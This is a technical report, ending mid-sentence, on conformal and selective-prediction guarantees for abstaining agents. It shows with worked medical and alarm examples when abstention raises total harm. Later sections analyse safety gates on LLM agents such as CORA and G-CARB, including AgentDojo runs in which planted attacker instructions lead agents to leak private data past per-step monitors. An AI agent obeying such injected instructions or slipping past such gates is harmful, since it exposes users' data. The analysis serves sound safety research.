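# Why formally guaranteed abstention can make an agent less safe than plain prediction

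## How an agent abstains and what makes the abstention guaranteed

Selective prediction is a branch of machine learning that studies systems that act on their predictions only when they are confident. Otherwise the system abstains, which means it stops, waits or hands the case to a person. Engineers have worked on the idea since the 1950s, often under the name "reject option". Since the late 1990s statisticians have added methods that let a designer choose an error rate in advance, say 10 per cent, and prove that the system keeps to it. The best known of these methods is conformal prediction. The proofs assume nothing about how the predictor works internally, which makes them attractive for neural networks.

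An agent with a proven error rate is often safer than one that always acts on its best guess. But the proven rate counts only one kind of event. The harm an agent does also depends on which cases it gets wrong and what happens to the cases it declines. How closely the rate reflects the harm depends on the details of the methods.

### A predictor that can decline

In an invented example, a program reads chest X-rays in an emergency department and gives a probability to each of three labels: lungs clear, pneumonia and collapsed lung. The highest probability is its confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, the program acts on the most probable label, and the patient goes home, gets antibiotics or gets a chest drain. If not, the program abstains and the scan joins a radiologist's queue. The queue is the fallback, which is whatever happens when an agent abstains. A fallback can be no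 action, a default manoeuvre such as braking, or a human decision.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write such a system as a pair. A classifier $f$ gives the answer, and a selection function $g$ equals 1 when the confidence reaches the threshold and 0 when the output is "don't know". Two numbers then describe its performance:

$$\phi = E[g(X)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi}$$

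Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the true answer, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The acceptance rate $\phi$ is the share of cases on which the agent acts, and the selective risk $R$ is the error rate among those cases. Neither formula has a term for the fallback. A declined scan has $g = 0$ and drops out of the numerator, whether the radiologist reads it in five minutes or in nine hours.

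Two simpler agents serve as baselines. Plain prediction always acts on the most probable label, so its acceptance rate is 1 and its selective risk is the ordinary error rate. The uncalibrated threshold abstains below a confidence level set by hand, such as 0.8. A network with 0.8 confidence need not be right 80 per cent of the time, so the hand-set level does not guarantee any particular error rate. It may still work well. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, say that such heuristics for language models perform strongly in practice, and object only that they lack a formal guarantee.

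*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) presents two standard ways to formulate the problem of choosing the threshold. One is to cap the selective risk and accept as many cases as possible. The other is to fix a minimum acceptance rate and make the selective risk as small as possible. Most of the guaranteed methods cap a risk. If someone can assign numerical penalties to an error and to an abstention, Chow's rule gives the threshold, but Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that anyone can set those penalties sensibly for, say, an autopilot that disengages.

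Geifman and El-Yaniv tested a cap on the error rate with a network that classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 benchmark into ten classes. Under plain prediction, the network's error rate was about 6.5 per cent. They asked for an error rate of at most 1 per cent, guaranteed with 99.9 per cent confidence. On fresh test images, the resulting agent accepted 78.6 per cent and erred on 0.92 per cent of those. The error rate excludes the other fifth of the images, on which the agent abstained.

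### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999. Its output is a set of answers rather than a single answer. In the widely used "split" version, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, lay it out, the predictor is already trained and the designer does the following:

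1. Set aside a calibration set of $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Score each one by how badly the predictor did on it. A common choice is one minus the probability that the predictor gave to the true label.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one numbered $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the designer will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $\hat q$.
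4. For a new case, compute the score that each possible label would have if it were the true one, and put into the set every label whose score is at most $\hat q$.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The simplest way to turn the set into a decision is to act when it contains exactly one label and abstain otherwise.

Suppose the hospital has 99 calibration scans and chooses $\alpha = 0.1$. Then $(99+1) \times 0.9 = 90$, and the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Say that score is 0.62. A label then enters the set when the program gives it a probability of at least 0.38. Four new patients might fare like this:

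| Clear | Pneumonia | Collapsed lung | Labels in the set | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 | clear | acts: sends the patient home |
| 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 | clear, pneumonia | abstains |
| 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | none | abstains |
| 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 | clear | acts: sends the patient home |

The last row is a little alarming because the program acts on a label to which it gives a probability of 0.40, yet abstains on one to which it gives 0.48. Under the one-label rule, it abstains when a second label also reaches the threshold, so a set with one label isn't necessarily a confident prediction. Abstentions can also come from empty sets. With a better predictor, the 90th score might be 0.30, so a label would need a probability of at least 0.70 to enter the set. Two labels couldn't both have probabilities that high, so every abstention would come from an empty set.

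### Why the guarantee holds for any score

The proof ranks the new scan's score (the one for its true label, which nobody yet knows) together with the 99 calibration scores, assuming no ties. If the new case is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, which is the condition for the true label to be in the set. For general $n$, the chance of ranking at or below the $k$-th smallest calibration score is $k/(n+1)$. Step 3 uses $n+1$ because the new case also takes a place in the ranking. With fewer than nine calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the method puts every label in every set and the program never acts.

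The guarantee depends on the new case being "no different in kind" from the calibration cases. The precise condition is exchangeability, which Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) define in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* to mean that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case in any order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but the proof does not require independence, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. For example, one hundred scans drawn from an archive without replacement are exchangeable but not independent. Scans from a machine the hospital bought after calibration are generally not exchangeable with the old ones.

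Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) stress in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* that selecting cases can also break the condition. The 90 per cent in the example holds for all incoming scans taken together, but not necessarily for the scans the program acts on, since those are a selected group.

The proof uses only the new score's place in a ranking, so the guarantee holds even if the score is bad. A bad score does, however, make the sets less useful. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case, in which the score is random noise and each set is a random sample of the labels, large enough to contain the truth as often as promised. In the hospital, each of the three labels would enter with a probability of about 0.9. Roughly 3 per cent of the sets would then hold exactly one label, and by symmetry that label would be wrong two times in three. The program would therefore abstain on about 97 per cent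 of patients and mistreat two thirds of the rest, while still meeting its 90 per cent guarantee.

The 90 per cent probability is an average over new cases and over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. The hospital draws only one set and keeps it, so its true rate depends on which set it drew. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this rate, a Beta distribution with parameters $n+1-l$ and $l$, where $l$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With 99 scans, the rate has a standard deviation of about three percentage points; with 1,000, it is typically between 88 and 92 per cent.

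Coverage is much less reliable when the calibration sample is small. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeatedly calibrated a classifier of colon-tissue images with a target of 90 per cent coverage. With ten calibration images, 19 per cent of the calibrations delivered less than 85 per cent coverage, close to the formula's prediction ($0.85^{10}$, or about 20 per cent). With 200 images, shortfalls of that size disappeared. They rightly object that "valid for any sample size", though true of the theorem, is misleading advice for a clinic that calibrates only once.

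### Conformal risk control: a bound on an average loss

Leaving the true label out of a set is only one way to fail. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to other losses. The designer picks a loss that never exceeds some maximum $B$ and a setting $\lambda$ that makes the system more cautious as it rises. Let $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss on the calibration set at setting $\lambda$. The method picks the least cautious setting that passes a test:

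$$\hat\lambda = \inf\Big\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\Big\}$$

The expected loss on a new case is then at most $\alpha$. The argument resembles the one about ranks. The term $B/(n+1)$ comes from assuming that the new case incurs the worst possible loss, and the bound then follows from exchangeability. In one test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues capped the average share of polyp pixels that a model misses at 10 per cent. With 1,000 calibration images and 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87 per cent, close to the cap, as the method's designers intend.

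Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply this to abstention by a language model. The model samples several answers to a question, and the confidence score measures how well they agree. The model abstains when the score is below $\lambda$. The loss is 1 when the model answers wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. A model that always abstains therefore has zero loss, so they look for the lowest $\lambda$ that passes the test.

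With the hospital's figures and the same loss, the test requires (accepted errors + 1)/100 to be at most 0.1, so the threshold can fall as long as no more than nine of the 99 calibration scans are both accepted and misread. If the program misreads nine or fewer scans in total, the threshold falls to its minimum and the program never abstains. The agent then acts exactly as it would under plain prediction, but still has the guarantee. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 whenever the set leaves out the true label. At most nine of the 99 scores can then lie above the threshold, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest score.

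The proof also requires that no case's loss increase as the setting becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues show by example that without this requirement, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever $\alpha$ the designer chose. Replacing each case's loss at a given setting with the highest loss it takes at that setting or any more cautious one restores the guarantee, but can require far more caution than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with a gentler one that smooths only the average curve, but whose guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

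### Learn-then-test: a bound that holds with stated confidence

Selective risk is a quantity that breaks this requirement. If the program accepts ten scans and misreads one, its selective risk is 10 per cent. Raise the threshold until only two scans remain, the misread one among them, and the selective risk is 50 per cent. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, handle such cases by treating each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. The guarantee takes a different form:

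$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The true risk of the chosen threshold is at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. Conformal risk control bounds only the average risk over such draws.

For each threshold on a grid, the null hypothesis is that the risk exceeds $\alpha$. For abstention, the test is an exact binomial test. If $m$ calibration cases pass the threshold and $k$ of them are errors, the p-value is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors in $m$ trials when the true error rate is $\alpha$. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance, so the procedure must limit the probability of approving even one bad threshold to $\delta$. The simplest correction tests each threshold at level $\delta$ divided by the number of thresholds. When stricter thresholds are more likely to be safe,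 a better method is to fix the order in advance, test from the strictest down at the full level $\delta$, and stop at the first threshold that fails. The designer may then use any threshold that passed, normally the lowest.

Let $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both be 0.1. If 60 of the hospital's 99 scans pass a threshold and the program misreads two of them, the p-value is 0.053 and the method keeps the threshold. With three misread, the p-value is 0.137 and the threshold fails, although the observed error rate is only 5 per cent. If all 99 scans pass, the test allows five errors, while conformal risk control allows nine. A threshold so strict that fewer than 22 scans pass it will fail the test even with no errors. (In their experiment on abstention, Angelopoulos and colleagues drop thresholds that fewer than 25 calibration cases pass.) If every threshold fails, the method returns nothing, and the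 hospital has no guaranteed agent to deploy. The binomial test also assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

### Two meanings of "coverage"

Papers in this field use the word "coverage" for two different things. In selective prediction it means the share of cases on which the system acts, which this report calls the acceptance rate. In conformal prediction it means the probability that the set contains the true answer, which this report calls set coverage. Xu and colleagues, who combine the two techniques, use both senses in one paper. The two can differ greatly. The program with the random score has a set coverage of 90 per cent but an acceptance rate of about 3 per cent.

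"Error rate" is also ambiguous, because a guarantee may count errors over all cases or only over those on which the agent acts. In this report, an agent is safer if it causes less total harm, which is the expected harm over all cases, including those left to the fallback. A patient or a passenger has reason to care about total harm, but none of the three methods measures it unless someone writes it into the loss. Plain prediction is the main baseline. The second is the uncalibrated threshold, which also abstains and so helps separate the effect of the guarantee from the effect of abstaining.

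When does an agent whose abstention carries a formal guarantee cause more total harm than the same predictor would under plain prediction, and when does it cause more than that predictor would under an uncalibrated threshold?

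## What exactly the guarantee bounds

Either question turns on which number the guarantee holds down. Suppose the hospital calibrates its X-ray program for 90 per cent set coverage, and the program then handles 1,000 patients under the one-label rule. These are invented counts:

| True condition | Patients | Acts, right | Acts, wrong | Abstains, truth in set | Abstains, truth not in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
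| Clear | 700 | 470 | 14 | 196 | 20 |
| Pneumonia | 260 | 118 | 18 | 104 | 20 |
| Collapsed lung | 40 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 50 | 306 | 44 |

The last column holds patients whose set was empty or contained two wrong labels.

### Five quantities from the same patients

As before, $f$ is the classifier and $g$ is the selection function. The prediction set is $C(X)$, and $S$ is the group of severe conditions, here only collapsed lung. The harm of an action is $h$, and the harm of the fallback is $h_0$.

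| Quantity | Formula | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set coverage | $P(Y \in C(X))$ | (600 + 306) / 1,000 | 90.6% |
| Selective risk | $P(f(X) \neq Y \mid g(X)=1)$ | 50 / 650 | 7.7% |
| Joint risk | $P(f(X) \neq Y,\ g(X)=1)$ | 50 / 1,000 | 5.0% |
| Severe-case miss rate | $P(f(X) \neq Y,\ g(X)=1 \mid Y \in S)$ | 18 / 40 | 45% |
| Total harm | $E[g(X)\,h(f(X),Y) + (1-g(X))\,h_0(X,Y)]$ | 2,318 / 1,000 | 2.3 points |

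The fourth formula counts every wrong action on a severe case as harmful. To calculate total harm, someone has to choose a weight for each outcome. Here a wrong action adds 100 points for a collapsed lung, 10 for pneumonia and 1 for clear lungs, and waiting for a radiologist adds 20, 1 and 0 respectively. With these weights, the 18 mistreated collapsed lungs account for 78 per cent of all harm. The second term of the formula measures harm from the fallback. It contributes 14 per cent, and a longer queue would raise that share.

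The hospital's guarantee covers the first row of that table. It also caps joint risk, because a single-label set with the wrong label leaves out the true label. If set coverage is at least 90 per cent, joint risk can't exceed 10 per cent. The hospital earlier used conformal risk control to cap joint risk directly and learn-then-test to cap selective risk.

None of these caps does much to protect the 40 patients with a collapsed lung. A joint risk of 5 per cent allows 50 wrong actions, so the program could mistreat all 40 and still stay under the cap. In general, the miss rate for severe cases can be as high as the joint risk divided by the share of severe cases. For rare conditions that ratio easily exceeds 1, so the cap doesn't limit the miss rate at all.

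A few methods come closer to bounding total harm. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) certifies a utility alongside selective risk. The utility is $E[Av - c(1-A)]$, where $A$ is 1 when the system accepts a case and 0 when it abstains, $v$ is the value of an accepted case, and $c$ is the penalty for an abstention. But $c$ is the same for every case, so leaving a healthy patient in the queue counts as much as leaving one with a collapsed lung there.

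### How a 5 per cent budget allows one wrong action in four

Selective risk is joint risk divided by the acceptance rate. In the table that is 0.05 / 0.65, or 7.7 per cent. If the program acted on only 200 of the 1,000 patients and still made 50 mistakes, joint risk would stay at 5 per cent, but selective risk would be

$$\frac{0.05}{0.20} = 0.25.$$

One action in four would be wrong. At an acceptance rate of 5 per cent, every action could be.

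Conformal risk control picks the least cautious threshold that fits the error budget. If it accepts only 20 per cent of cases, the usual reason is that a less cautious threshold would exceed the budget. With a budget of 5 per cent of all cases, about a quarter of the accepted cases are then errors. A low acceptance rate under this method is therefore a warning about the actions the program still takes, whereas with an ordinary confidence score it usually means that the program is acting only on its safest cases.

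Joint risk is still the right measure for some purposes. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) defines both joint and selective risk for losses of any size between 0 and 1, and recommends joint risk when there is a fixed risk budget. Capping joint risk at $\alpha$ limits the expected loss over $m$ cases to $\alpha m$, however many of them the system accepts. The paper recommends selective risk when the system should act only on low-risk cases, since a cap on joint risk allows a few risky ones. A hospital manager who answers for the year's mistakes might want joint risk capped, while a patient whom the program has just sent home would want the cap on selective risk.

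### CORA: a joint-risk formula with a selective-risk description

The two are easy to confuse in prose. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, put a safety gate on agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. The agent proposes an action, and a separate model, the Guardian, gives it a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1. If $s$ is at most a threshold $\tau$, the phone executes the action. If not, another model, the Diagnostician, recommends that the agent abort, reconsider or ask the user to confirm. Conformal risk control sets $\tau$ so that

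$$E\big[\ell \cdot \mathbb{1}\{s \le \tau\}\big] \le \alpha,$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a harmful action. A rejected action has a loss of 0 but stays in the average. The formula therefore caps harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions, which is joint risk. Yet Feng and colleagues tell users that a setting of $\alpha = 0.01$ ensures that, on average, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". That would be a cap on selective risk, and the formula doesn't provide one. If the gate executed one proposed action in five, 5 per cent of the executed actions could be harmful.

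In their experiments the gate executes most actions, so the two rates are close. They still rank the agents differently. On an equal mix of harmful and harmless phone tasks, the results for CORA and for AutoGLM, the agent it wraps, come to:

| Per 1,000 proposed actions | Executed | Harmful and executed | Harmful share of executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM without the gate | 722 | 17.9 | 2.48% |
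| CORA | 897 | 21.9 | 2.44% |

By joint risk the agent with the guarantee did about a fifth more harm than the agent without it. By selective risk they were level. (On the harmful tasks alone the gap is wider in both directions, but those figures don't fit the definitions that Feng and colleagues give. For three of the eight methods, the harmful share of executed actions is lower than the harmful share of all actions, which is impossible.)

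Another of their tests compared the calibrated threshold with five uncalibrated ones set by hand, using 1,075 held-out cases and a budget of 5 per cent. The hand-set thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.9, executed 86 to 89 per cent of actions and let through harmful ones in 0.56 to 1.86 per cent of cases. The calibrated threshold, 0.952, executed 90 per cent of actions and let through harmful ones in 2.42 per cent of cases. The guaranteed gate therefore met its budget but let through more harmful actions than any of the five hand-set thresholds. The method should behave this way, because it uses whatever budget the designer allows, and 5 per cent was a loose limit for this Guardian.

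The cap also applies only to actions that the gate accepts. In a test of the Diagnostician at the same calibrated threshold, 93.3 per cent of actions were executed and executed harm was 5.67 per cent, above the budget. This is probably because some rejected actions went ahead after a diagnosis, and the calibrated loss does not include those.

In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) want an error budget for language models that organisations keep updating on their own data. They object that the closest existing method controls risk over all cases, and they propose a replacement that controls selective risk instead.

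### Fewer false confirmations, the same false share

Even a guarantee about severe cases can leave the agent's actions unreliable. When surgeons remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery, they should expose the anatomy in a standard way, called the "critical view of safety", before placing the first clip, to reduce the risk of cutting the bile duct. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) tested a program that analyses the 90 seconds of video before the first clip. It either confirms the view or abstains by asking the surgeon to verify it. A confirmation is false if it contradicts the majority verdict of three experts.

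They compared two rules, both with a formal guarantee. Standard conformal calibration caps the share of insufficient views that the program confirms at 10 per cent on average. The certified rule uses learn-then-test to cap the same share with 90 per cent confidence, overall and in several subgroups. If insufficient views are the severe cases, both rules cap the severe-case miss rate. On 300 test videos, 238 of them insufficient, the results were:

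| | Standard calibration | Certified rule |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmations per 100 videos (acceptance rate) | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| False confirmations per 100 videos (joint risk) | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Insufficient views confirmed (severe-case miss rate) | 25 of 238 (10.5%) | 7 of 238 (2.9%) |
| False share of confirmations (selective risk) | 25 of 54 (46%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The certified rule removed almost three quarters of the false confirmations, and the remaining confirmations were no more trustworthy than before. The stricter threshold cut false confirmations from 25 to 7 and correct ones from 29 to 8, which is nearly the same factor, so their ratio hardly moved. If $\pi$ is the share of insufficient views, $m$ the severe-case miss rate and $s$ the share of sufficient views that the program confirms, then

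$$R = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)s}.$$

The guarantee bounds $m$ but not $\pi$ or $s$. Here $\pi$ is 79 per cent, which alone makes a low selective risk hard to reach. Even if the program had confirmed all 62 sufficient views and made the same 7 errors, 10 per cent of its confirmations would have been false.

The certified rule is safer if the harm comes from false confirmations that mislead a surgeon, because it produces far fewer of them. A confirmation is also some evidence that the view is sufficient, raising the probability from 21 to 53 per cent. But a surgeon who hears that the rule is certified at 10 per cent may well assume that nine in ten confirmations are correct, when only about half are.

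The share of confirmations that are false can fall under certification. With a second scoring model, it fell from 47 per cent (26 of 55) to 32 per cent (6 of 19). These numbers are small, and Xiang and colleagues calculated the shares only after seeing the test labels. They also tried to certify the false share directly. On their 700 development videos, neither scoring model had a threshold that they could certify for a false share of 30 per cent or less.

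### What an average guarantee allows

The standard calibration guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. Kladny and colleagues give a bound under which, if 100 hospitals each calibrated once on their own 99 scans, about six could have set coverage below 85 per cent until they recalibrated.

The surgical study shows the same effect for limits on several groups at once. Xiang and colleagues resampled 1,000 calibration sets from their development videos. With the main scoring model, a conformal rule that protects each group on average broke at least one group's limit in 32 per cent of the calibrations, compared with 1.6 per cent for the certified rule. But the stricter protection led the certified rule to confirm fewer sufficient views on time in the test videos, 6 of 62 compared with 11 for the average-based rule.

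Averages are weakest where a system often does nothing. Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, want to pick out cancer patients who are unlikely to suffer an adverse event within a few months, for instance to offer them gentler treatment. One of their methods controls the false discovery rate. For a cohort of patients, the false discovery proportion is

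$$\mathrm{FDP} = \frac{\text{selected patients who have the event}}{\max(1,\ \text{selected patients})},$$

and the false discovery rate is its average. A cohort in which the method selects nobody counts as zero.

They then describe an extreme case with 100 cohorts from the same population. The method selects nobody in 90 of them, and in the other ten it selects only patients who go on to have the event. The error rate averaged over the cohorts is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, so the method meets its 10 per cent target even though every selection it makes is wrong.

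The case depends on counting an empty selection as zero. Sesia and Svetnik prove that the false discovery rate is an average of a product: the probability of selecting anyone times the event rate among the selected when there is a selection. Here the product is $0.1 \times 1$. This product has the same form as joint risk, with cohorts in place of patients. Their example averages over cohorts, but the false discovery rate also averages over calibration sets. A rate of 0.1 would therefore also be possible if nine in ten calibrated rules selected nobody and the tenth selected only patients who have the event. Bai and Jin's selective measure also counts an empty selection as zero.

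Real methods do better than the extreme case, but they show the same tendency. In simulations based on the records of 7,000 lung-cancer patients, the average false discovery proportion stayed below 10 per cent for every calibrated method. At time horizons where selections were rare, the event rate among selected patients could be higher. Sesia and Svetnik add a further abstention as a remedy. They resample the cohort to estimate how likely the method is to select anyone, and select nobody if the estimate is below 0.9. In the extreme case, this would prevent all the bad selections. When they expect few selections, they prefer learn-then-test, which caps the event rate among selected patients with stated confidence, however few there are.

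### A bound per step and a bound per task

So far each case has been one decision. Software agents make dozens of decisions in a task, and a guarantee for each decision is much weaker than it sounds. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent risk of a harmful error at each of 50 steps and goes through all of them. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395,$$

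or about 39 per cent. Independence is an assumption, and the usual guarantees don't supply it. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, sets out what follows without it. For $K$ steps with a risk of at most $\alpha$ each, the risk per task is at most $K\alpha$, here 50 per cent, and it reaches that level when no two errors ever fall in the same task. The product formula gives a valid upper bound only if each step's guarantee holds among the tasks in which all earlier steps succeeded. If the errors always fall in the same tasks, the risk per task is 1 per cent. The same guarantee per step is thus compatible with anything from 1 to 50 per cent per task.

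In practice, errors tend to cluster somewhat. Li studied language models that first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. Some samples were hard at both stages, so errors at the two tended to occur together, with a correlation that ranged from about 0 to 0.78 depending on the task.

A designer can divide the allowed risk among the steps, which is valid however the errors at different steps depend on each other. To keep the risk per task at 10 per cent over 50 steps, an equal division allows each step 0.2 per cent. Split conformal prediction then needs at least 499 calibration cases for a step to exclude any label from a prediction set. The lower risk per step also makes the sets larger, so the agent abstains more often. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) addresses a related gap in systems that pass hard queries from one language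 model to a larger one. Existing guarantees for such systems do not show how many wrong accepted answers each stage contributes over all queries.

The alternative is to treat the whole task as one case. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies conformal risk control to whole agent runs. Exchangeability then has to hold only between runs, so the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way. The loss can reflect one severe step or several moderate ones that add up.

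### Harm that no single step contains

Some harms arise only from a combination of actions within a task. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. Reading the certificate and sending a note are each fine alone, so labelling each action separately can miss the leak.

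Labelling the email as harmful does not fully solve the problem if the guarantee limits the rate of harmful steps. Suppose every run has 20 steps and 30 per cent of runs leak data at the last step. No run then has a harmful-step rate above 1/20, or 5 per cent, so an agent that executes every step meets a 5 per cent limit while leaking data in 30 per cent of its tasks.

Yu and colleagues found this happening on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the data an agent reads may contain planted instructions from an attacker. They replayed 984 logged runs from each of two language models and calibrated a gate on the harmful-step rate:

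| Model and budget | Harmful-step rate | Runs with harm, step-rate gate | Runs with harm, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The gate met its budget every time, but in three of the four settings as many runs ended in harm as with no gate.

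Their own method, CARB, records harmful events over the whole run. The loss is 1 if any such event occurs before the gate stops the agent, even if the harm is later repaired. Conformal risk control then sets the gate's threshold. With a budget of 5 per cent, harm occurred in 3.5 per cent of runs for Qwen2.5 and 4.1 per cent for Qwen3. These results don't cleanly compare the two kinds of budget, because the step-rate gate received only the proposed action as input, while the CARB gates also received earlier actions. The step-rate gate is also not a copy of CORA.

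How well a gate handles harm of this kind depends heavily on the information it has. Suppose a share $p$ of runs would end in a leak and the rest in a harmless email, and the gate's scores are the same for both. It must then let both through with the same probability $q$. The expected harm is $pq$, so to keep it below $\alpha$ the gate must block at least $1-\alpha/p$ of the harmless emails. With $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is 80 per cent. In a constructed test with 80 leaks and 80 matching public messages, a gate given only the proposed email blocked all 160. G-CARB, the version of CARB that tracks private data across actions, blocked every leak and none of the public messages.

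On AgentDojo, a random selection of earlier records did about as well as the selection that followed the private data. With the random selection and a 5 per cent budget, the gate interrupted 52 per cent of the Qwen2.5 runs, and the share of tasks that the agent finished by itself fell from 43.6 to 16.8 per cent. On Qwen3, the gate interrupted 99 per cent of runs. The bound also covers only events that the ledger can detect. The ledger finds private data by exact matching, so a paraphrased leak may not count as harm.

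## When abstaining does more harm than acting on the best guess

The gate that interrupted 99 per cent of Qwen3's runs kept harmful events within its budget, but the interrupted tasks still needed someone to finish them. Whether abstention makes an agent safer than plain prediction depends on what happens to the cases it declines. Suppose both use the same predictor, and the abstaining agent acts exactly as plain prediction would on every case it accepts. With $g$, $h$ and $h_0$ as in the formula for total harm, the two totals are

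$$H_{\text{abstain}} = E[g\,h + (1-g)\,h_0], \qquad H_{\text{plain}} = E[g\,h + (1-g)\,h].$$

The accepted cases contribute the same amount to both, so they cancel:

$$H_{\text{abstain}} - H_{\text{plain}} = E[(1-g)(h_0 - h)] = (1-\phi)\,E[h_0 - h \mid g = 0].$$

Abstaining raises total harm if, on average over the abstained cases, the fallback does more harm than the prediction would have done. The guaranteed error rate is not part of this comparison. Selective risk and joint risk both describe errors on accepted cases, which cause the same harm whether or not the agent can abstain on others. Set coverage includes the abstained cases, but it measures only whether the true answer was in the set. The guarantee affects the comparison indirectly, by setting the threshold that determines which cases go to the fallback.

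Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, derive the same identity for medical triage. The loss of a system that sends some cases to doctors, minus the loss of full automation, equals the doctors' loss minus the algorithm's, summed over the doctors' cases. They then tested triage on retinal photographs used to detect damage from diabetes. Doctors erred on about 5.5 per cent of the photographs and the algorithm on about 4 per cent, so the averages favour full automation. Yet the best division of the photographs between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5 per cent.

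The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40 per cent of the photographs, but its error rate on a small group was far above its average. Doctors could help with that group despite being worse than the algorithm overall, partly because automating the easy photographs let several doctors look at each hard one. Conversely, a fallback that is better on average may be worse on the cases it receives.

### One thousand alarms

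In an invented example, an agent at a monitoring centre handles 1,000 alarms, of which 40 are real emergencies. It can send help or ignore the alarm. A missed emergency costs 100 points of harm and a needless response costs 1. This is how plain prediction does, split by whether the guaranteed agent would accept the alarm:

| Plain prediction on | Alarms | Real | Missed | Needless responses | Harm |
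|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms the guaranteed agent accepts | 900 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 206 |
| Alarms it abstains on | 100 | 30 | 8 | 14 | 814 |
| All alarms | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 1,020 |

The guaranteed agent makes 8 errors on 900 accepted alarms, or 0.9 per cent, and so meets a 1 per cent bound on selective risk. Plain prediction errs on 3 per cent. The agent has also abstained in sensible places, since the predictor would have been wrong on 22 of the 100 alarms it declined. Its total harm still depends on the fallback:

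| Fallback for the 100 alarms | Harm from the fallback | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 3,000 | 3,206 |
| A reviewer misses 3 of the 30 emergencies and makes no needless response | 300 | 506 |
| Help goes to every alarm | 70 | 276 |

If abstaining means no response, the guaranteed agent does more than three times the harm of plain prediction. The difference is 3,000 − 814 = 2,186, which matches the 3,206 − 1,020 given by the identity. The agent does half the harm of plain prediction with the reviewer and about a quarter with automatic help. The error rate on accepted alarms is 0.9 per cent in all three cases.

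How good does the reviewer have to be? If the reviewer misses $m$ of the 30 emergencies and responds needlessly to $u$ of the 70 false alarms, abstention lowers total harm when

$$100m + u < 814.$$

A reviewer who never responds needlessly can miss up to eight emergencies, or 27 per cent of them, and still do less harm than the predictor. One who misses nine and makes no other mistake is right on 91 of the 100 alarms, compared with 78 for the predictor, but does more harm (900 points against 814) because all nine mistakes are of the more harmful kind. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the break-even point when some errors do more harm than others. The reviewer's time also counts as harm, so if the reviewer misses three emergencies, handing over the alarms is worthwhile only if each review adds less than about 5 points.

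*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) puts both costs into one formula for an environmental system that classifies days as safe or unsafe. The expected saving from handing over a case is

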